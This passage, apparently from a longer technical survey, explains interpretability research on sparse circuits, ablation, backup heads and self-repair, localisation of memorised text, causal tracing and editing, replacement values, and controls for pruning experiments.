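Each intermediate unit in the product reads a few of the layer's inputs, through the nonzero entries in its part of A, and writes to a few of the layer's outputs, through B. Yan and colleagues choose A and B to keep the layer's outputs on calibration text close to the originals, which is also SparseGPT's goal, while limiting the total number of nonzero entries. To find a circuit, they rank the units by their estimated effect on a task. They then test the top units, first by holding all the other units at their average values and then by holding only the top units at theirs.

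The researchers replaced one MLP matrix at a time in several models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5-27B. Their method imitated the layer as well as methods that train a separate sparse network, using less than 1% as much data. It also found circuits with fewer edges.

Next, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The small errors added up, and the model's loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero entries further, with their positions fixed, lowered it to 3.44. Yan and colleagues also trained a model to be sparse from the start, with the same 26.8 million nonzero weights. It reached 3.45, but it needed 2.9 billion tokens of training text, compared with about 21 million for the replacement method. That model was only about 68% sparse, so this doesn't show that the method can match OpenAI's much sparser models.

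As a control, Yan and colleagues also split a matrix into two dense ones that reproduced it exactly. Circuits made of these dense units needed more edges, so Yan and colleagues concluded that sparse connections make circuits small. But each dense unit connects to all 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs of that matrix, so it has 3,840 edges by construction. The control would be more convincing if it also showed that the dense version needs more units.

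This approach comes closer than sparse training to showing where a dense model stores an ability, because the units approximate the model's own weights. However, a matrix can be split into sparse parts in many ways. A small circuit made of these units shows that the ability has a compact description, but the model may be organised differently.

### Do dense models work the same way?

A model that has to use few connections might learn to do a task differently from a dense model. If so, its circuits would be easy to read but would explain little about the models people use.

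Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and 75%-sparse versions of a model to predict the next step in short formal proofs. They compared the ten most important groups of connections in each version's circuits and found an overlap of 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give about 0.155. The most important attention heads seemed to overlap much more, at 0.666, but many heads had tied scores, and the ties were broken by numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. At other levels of sparsity, the groups of connections overlapped more than chance would predict. Two dense models that start from different random weights might also use different components for the same task, so low overlap doesn't prove that sparsity changed how the model does the task.

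Sparse and dense models overlap more when researchers start from a trained dense model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) kept training existing models while penalising each link through which one token attends to another. Their version of OLMo-7B used 0.44% of the possible links, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. On two tasks in GPT-2, the sparse and dense versions shared 40–50% of their most important attention heads. Draye and colleagues conclude that the model keeps part of its original method and reorganises the rest.

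Some evidence also suggests that sparse and dense models behave alike. Gao and colleagues found that both kinds of model predict largely the same tokens badly, with about as much overlap as two dense models trained from different random starts. The bracket-counting circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that the sparse model would lose track of nested brackets in long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They may count brackets in the same way, but weak models might also struggle with long lists for other reasons.

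Gao and colleagues answer the objection most directly by training a sparse model together with a particular dense one, linking them with *bridges*. Before each attention layer and each MLP, one small network translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs text partly through one model and partly through the other, and rewards predictions that match the dense model's own.

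A researcher can then change one channel in the sparse model and use a bridge to make the matching change in the dense one. Gao and colleagues tried this twice with a four-layer dense model. In the first test, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and set the sparse model's channel for quote type to its value for a single quotation mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, which had the expected effect, but a weaker one.

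These tests show that the dense model also represents the type of quotation mark and uses this to choose the closing mark. But bridges connect the two models' activations, not their weights, so they don't show which of the dense model's weights compute the answer. The dense model could be doing the same calculation with thousands of weights that also serve other tasks. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict which of the dense model's weights matter for quotation marks, then remove them and check whether the model loses that skill and little else.

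## Why can removing weights mislead about where an ability is stored?

Removing weights can show that a model needs them for an ability, but not that the ability is stored in them. Researchers who treat the damage as a map of storage reason in two steps:

1. The ability fails without these weights, so the model needs them for it.
2. The model needs these weights for the ability, so the ability is stored in them.

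If removing some weights destroys an ability, the model usually needed those weights for it, although the removal itself can sometimes disturb the rest of the model. That doesn't show the ability was stored in them. A model also needs weights that only carry information from one place to another, and a super weight, a single weight needed for almost everything the model does, holds no particular skill. An ability that survives the removal may still have been stored in the removed weights, because other weights may hold it too.

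### Two toy models

Imagine two tiny models, each with two parts called A and B.

In the either/or model, each of two parts, A and B, can do the whole job. A adds 2 to the score of the right answer. B adds 2 minus whatever A has added, so it adds nothing while A is working and 2 when A is removed.

In the chain model, A passes its output to B. When the model is asked for the cost of three $5 books plus $2 postage, A multiplies 3 by 5 and passes 15 to B, which adds 2.

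| Parts left in place | Either/or model | Chain model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Works | Works |
| A only | Works | Fails |
| B only | Works | Fails |
| Neither | Fails | Fails |

Removing one part at a time gives a misleading picture of both models. In the either/or model, neither part seems to matter, though each holds the whole skill. In the chain model, each part seems to hold the whole skill, though A can't add and B can't multiply.

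Pruning scores have the same problem with the either/or model. While A is working, B's output is zero, so the weight that passes this output on has an input of zero, and Wanda gives it a score of zero. SNIP does too, because changing the weight wouldn't change the loss. A researcher who removes the top-scoring weights will remove A's weight and leave B's in place.

### Backup heads

Something like the either/or model exists in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", and three attention heads help to write that name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that switching off all three heads changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. The preference is measured as a difference in logits, the raw scores that the model turns into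 probabilities. Earlier researchers had identified eight other heads that compensate. Removing these backups along with the three main heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once after the three main heads are gone. They rank the heads by how much this effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model alone. They also prove that measuring only the intact model can't always distinguish an idle backup from a useless component. However, the method needs a known set of main heads and finds backups only for that set.

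Whole layers can also compensate for each other. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a model with 7 billion weights and measured how much each layer added directly to the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far that score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. Without compensation, it should fall by at least that much, because the replacement can also disrupt later layers. When they removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

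Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models and measured the effect on ordinary text instead of a chosen task. Later components often made up for part of the loss, which is called *self-repair*, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the right token better without the head.

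Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair after a head is removed to normalisation, which doesn't require other components to take over the head's work. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by its typical size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing that head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The other 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

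### Backups and counterweights

Some apparent repair may already be happening before anything is removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair comes from *counterweights*, components that always oppose another component's signal in proportion to its strength.

Suppose that component A adds 4 to the right answer's score, and a second component, the counterweight, adds −0.25 times whatever A adds, which is −1. The total is 3. If a researcher removes A, the counterweight's −1 disappears too, so the score falls by 3 even though A was contributing 4. It can look as if the counterweight made up the missing 1 by taking over part of A's job, but it followed the same rule throughout and never had the skill.

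Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using the task of judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They changed these neurons in steps from their normal values to the values they take on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much 81 later components helped or hindered the right verdict.

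Of the 81 components, 68 changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that activates only after a failure should stay flat until then. Among those 68 components, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. The proportion of counterweights may be different in other components, because the researchers chose ones that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

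*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also supports the idea that this happens in intact models, reporting that layers correct one another several times on nearly every token.

The difference matters because a backup holds the skill and a counterweight doesn't. In the toy examples, you can tell them apart by removing each one on its own, since removing an idle backup changes nothing, while removing the counterweight raises the score from 3 to 4. Researchers disagree about which kind GPT-2 small has. Gong and colleagues describe its backup heads as dormant, but Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test on the same task were counterweights. Both groups agree that a small loss after removing a component is weak evidence that the component was unimportant.

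### Parts that are needed but not enough

Experiments that keep only the weights or heads thought to matter support something like the chain model. Models did badly on a task when Bair and colleagues kept only the chosen heads. Similarly, the model collapsed when Orgad and colleagues kept the weights for harmful answers and set all the others to zero. They conclude that these weights are necessary but not sufficient, and that the full mechanism includes general language abilities.

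However, almost any small set of weights would fail this test. The set for harmful answers is about 0.001% of the model, and no set that small could write a sentence by itself. Failing the test therefore can't show whether these weights store something specific to harmful answers or only pass it along. A gentler test is to keep the rest of the model at its average activations, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse models.

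### Can a method find text in a known place?

Nobody knows in advance where a model stores an ability, so it is hard to check a method for finding it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, got around this by choosing where the model would store new information. They took 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training text was collected. For each one, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons and trained only the weights those neurons write through until the model had memorised the definition. They then checked how many of the chosen neurons each method found.

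Chang and colleagues' other test used text that the models had memorised in ordinary training. The model saw the first 32 tokens of a passage and had to predict the next 48. They removed the neurons that a method selected for that passage, then measured how much accuracy fell on it and on the other memorised passages, and how much perplexity rose on ordinary text.

They compared five methods:

- **Hard Concrete and Slimming**, which they adapted from pruning, put a switch on every neuron. They train the switches so that the model can still recite the passage with as few neurons as possible.
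- **Integrated gradients** adds up a neuron's gradients as its activation grows from zero to its actual value.
- **Activations** multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of the weights it writes through, which makes it the closest of the five to Wanda.
- **Zero-Out** removes one neuron at a time and measures the change in loss.

These results are for Pythia-6.9B, where each method selected 0.5% of the neurons in each layer. Zero-Out wasn't run on this model. The planted text was in 0.1% of the neurons, so each method selected five times as many neurons as it had to find.

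| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 82.3% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 71.0% | 48.7 points | 11.3 points | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points | 0.37 |
| Activations | 59.5% | 26.8 points | 8.1 points | 0.45 |
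| Random neurons | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.02 |

Every method did far better than chance, and the pruning-based methods did best on both tests. The damage also spread to other memorised passages, especially when a method was good at erasing the target. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons identified for one mailing address also damaged other addresses, and damage spread similarly among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The deletion test can't show whether the method failed to isolate the right neurons or the model used the same ones for several related texts.

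The planted test is stronger evidence because the researchers knew which neurons they had changed. But it may be easier than the real problem, since they forced each definition into a small set of neurons and ordinary training doesn't. It also tests only whether a method can find the changed neurons, which still depend on the rest of the model to produce the text.

Removing neurons one at a time poorly predicted the effect of removing many together. When information was planted in 0.1% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, Zero-Out, which removes neurons one at a time, found 31.9% of them, while Hard Concrete, a pruning-based method, found 68.0%. Chang and colleagues think the pruning-based methods did better because they adjust the switches on many neurons at once. That would help them find backup components, whose effects show only when other components are off.

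The memorised text also seemed to be spread over many layers. Chang and colleagues found that removing about 300 neurons from a single layer of GPT-2 XL usually erased less of a memorised passage than removing the same number from across the model. The exception was an early layer, where removing neurons also damaged the other passages.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

If researchers knew where a model stored a fact, that should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known by GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. To find where each fact was, they used a method called *causal tracing*:

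1. Run the model on a prompt, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in, and save its activations.
2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle" and run it again. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery means that those layers' activations carry information about the answer.

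They then used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP matrix, to make the model give a false answer instead. They did this at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

Tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where people usually apply ROME to this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing results there.

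One weakness of the comparison is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Although the choice of layer explained less of the variation in those tests, tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

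Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A model builds up information over many layers, so a strong change in one layer might override what others have added. They note a difficulty with this idea, which is that later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a model. They tested only short factual prompts on two fairly small models.

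If changing a layer changes a model's answer, that layer can influence the answer, but the original fact may be stored elsewhere. In Chang and colleagues' planted test, models could memorise new text in neurons chosen at random, which supports a similar conclusion.

### Zero, the average or a value from another text

Removing a component means putting some other value in its place, and the choice of value affects the result. Zero is the simplest choice, but the later layers may never have received a zero there in training. Suppose a head's output averages 5 and always stays between 4.5 and 5.5, so that any information it carries is in the small differences. Setting the output to 0 moves it ten times as far from its average as it ever normally gets. The model might fail because of that jump, even if it didn't need the information.

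Replacing a component's output with its average removes the differences between inputs but keeps the usual level. That's why replacing LLaMA-2-7B's massive activations with their averages did no harm, while setting them to zero wrecked the model. If an ability fails after both zeroing and averaging, as maths did when Bair and colleagues tried them on five attention heads, the loss of a constant is a less likely explanation.

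An average can be an unnatural value too. The neuron that records the type of quotation mark in OpenAI's sparse model is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Its average over the two could be close to zero, a value it might never take inside a string. Researchers sometimes use *resampling* instead, which replaces the component's output with its output on another text. The component really produces this value, but it can carry misleading information. For example, replacing a double-mark signal with a single-mark signal gives the model the wrong answer instead of just removing the right one.

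Ahmad and colleagues put all these replacements on one scale, which they call the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the component at its normal value, 0 puts it halfway between its values on two opposite prompts, and −1 gives it the opposite prompt's value. If the normal value is *a* and the opposite prompt's value is *b*, replacing the component's output with *v* gives a dose of

(2*v* − *a* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

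Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Starting from the true statement, these are the doses:

| Replacement value | Dose | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (unchanged) | +1 | Normal strength |
| 5 (average over a dataset) | +0.5 | Half strength |
| 4 (halfway between the two) | 0 | Removed |
| 2 (value from the false statement) | −1 | Reversed |
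| 0 | −2 | Reversed and twice as strong |

For the true statement, setting this neuron to zero reverses its signal at twice the normal strength instead of removing it. For the false statement, the same zero gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct signal. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over a whole dataset may not remove the signal either, because that average needn't fall halfway between its values for the two statements. Two researchers could therefore remove the same neuron and disagree about its importance because they had given it different doses.

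The three replacements also affect normalisation differently. Rushing and Nanda compared them for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. Zeroing the head shrank the number that the model divides by to normalise on all of these tokens, using the average did so on 98.75%, and resampling on 90.66%. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the right token's score, even though the head had been helping that token.

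Setting a single weight to zero also removes any constant amount it adds to the output. Researchers can add that amount back as a bias, as in STADE, so that pruning the weight removes only the part of its contribution that varies with the text.

### Abilities that come back

A lost ability that returns easily probably wasn't all in the deleted weights. A little training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers that Orgad and colleagues had removed, and a change to the activations helped pruned reasoning models finish more of their answers. Recovery by training is the harder kind to interpret, because there are at least three explanations:

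- The remaining weights still held the knowledge, and the training repaired the route to it.
- The remaining weights held part of it, which made the rest quicker to learn.
- The model learned it again from the new examples.

A researcher can distinguish the last explanation from the others by retraining the model on only some of what it lost. Suppose a pruned model forgets the capitals of Chile and Peru, and the researcher retrains it on Chile's alone. If the model can then name Peru's, it must already have had that fact somewhere, because the training examples didn't contain it. Giving the same training to a model that never knew either fact could help check whether the training simply improves guessing.

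If a better prompt restores a pruned model's performance, that is more direct evidence that the ability survived pruning than a recovery that requires changing the weights, provided the prompt doesn't supply the missing knowledge. For example, reminding the model of the expected answer format can't teach it the capital of Peru, but it can restore a score that fell because the model had stopped following the format.

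Retraining may also put an ability somewhere new. Huang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B learned school maths about as well when they zeroed a chosen set of neurons and trained the rest as when they trained only the chosen set. Finding a recovered ability in other layers is therefore good evidence that those layers can hold it, but weak evidence that they held it before the pruning.

### Controls and what they rule out

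Each control tests a different explanation for why an ability failed:

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Remove random weights of matching size from the same layers | Removing any similar weights would have done this |
| Remove other components that do equal damage | The result depends only on how badly the model was damaged |
| Test tasks that weren't used to choose the weights | The weights serve the wording or format of one test |
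| Look for a two-way dissociation | One ability is simply easier to damage than the other |
| Choose the weights again from new samples | The choice depends on quirks of a few texts |
| Scale the weights up as well as removing them | The removal only caused general damage |
| Remove suspected backups too | The ability survived because other components took over |

The random weights need to match the chosen ones in size and layer because removing large weights tends to do more damage, and some layers are more sensitive than others. For example, the mask-shuffling experiments found that the number of weights kept in each layer explained most of what SNIP's choices achieved in untrained classifiers. But random weights are often a weak comparison. Removing random neurons barely changed the model in Chang and colleagues' experiments, so a larger effect from removing the chosen neurons shows only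 that they matter more than most.

Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2 small, they picked the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and change to the model's output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backups. The ranking put a backup above another head only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 94% after removing the main heads. The backups' growing importance therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much damage the removal did.

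Testing on new tasks helps separate a skill from the way a benchmark measures it. Bair and colleagues chose attention heads using word problems and found that removing them also damaged plain arithmetic, so the heads probably do more than handle the word-problem format. Testing unrelated tasks is just as important, because removing weights that every task needs would also damage arithmetic.

In a *two-way dissociation*, removing one set of weights damages maths and spares reading, while removing another set does the reverse. The first result alone could mean that maths is more fragile than reading. Even ordinary pruning, which isn't aimed at any ability, can look selective because it lowers scores more on hard tests such as MMLU than on simple ones.

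Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights for harmful answers largely spared trivia, but removing the weights for trivia also impaired harmful answers. This could happen if harmful answers need facts but trivia answers don't need whatever produces harmful answers. A one-way result like this doesn't necessarily mean that the experiment failed, but it is weaker evidence that the two abilities are stored separately than a two-way result would be.

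A method that chooses the same weights from a different sample is consistent, but it can still be wrong, because the same bias can affect both choices. Part of MathNeuro's consistency, for example, comes from the sizes of the weights, which are the same for every sample.

If enlarging some weights improves a model's maths and removing them damages it, as in MathNeuro, those weights probably help with maths. But they could be just one step in a longer process, as a radio's volume control affects how loud the music is without containing the music.
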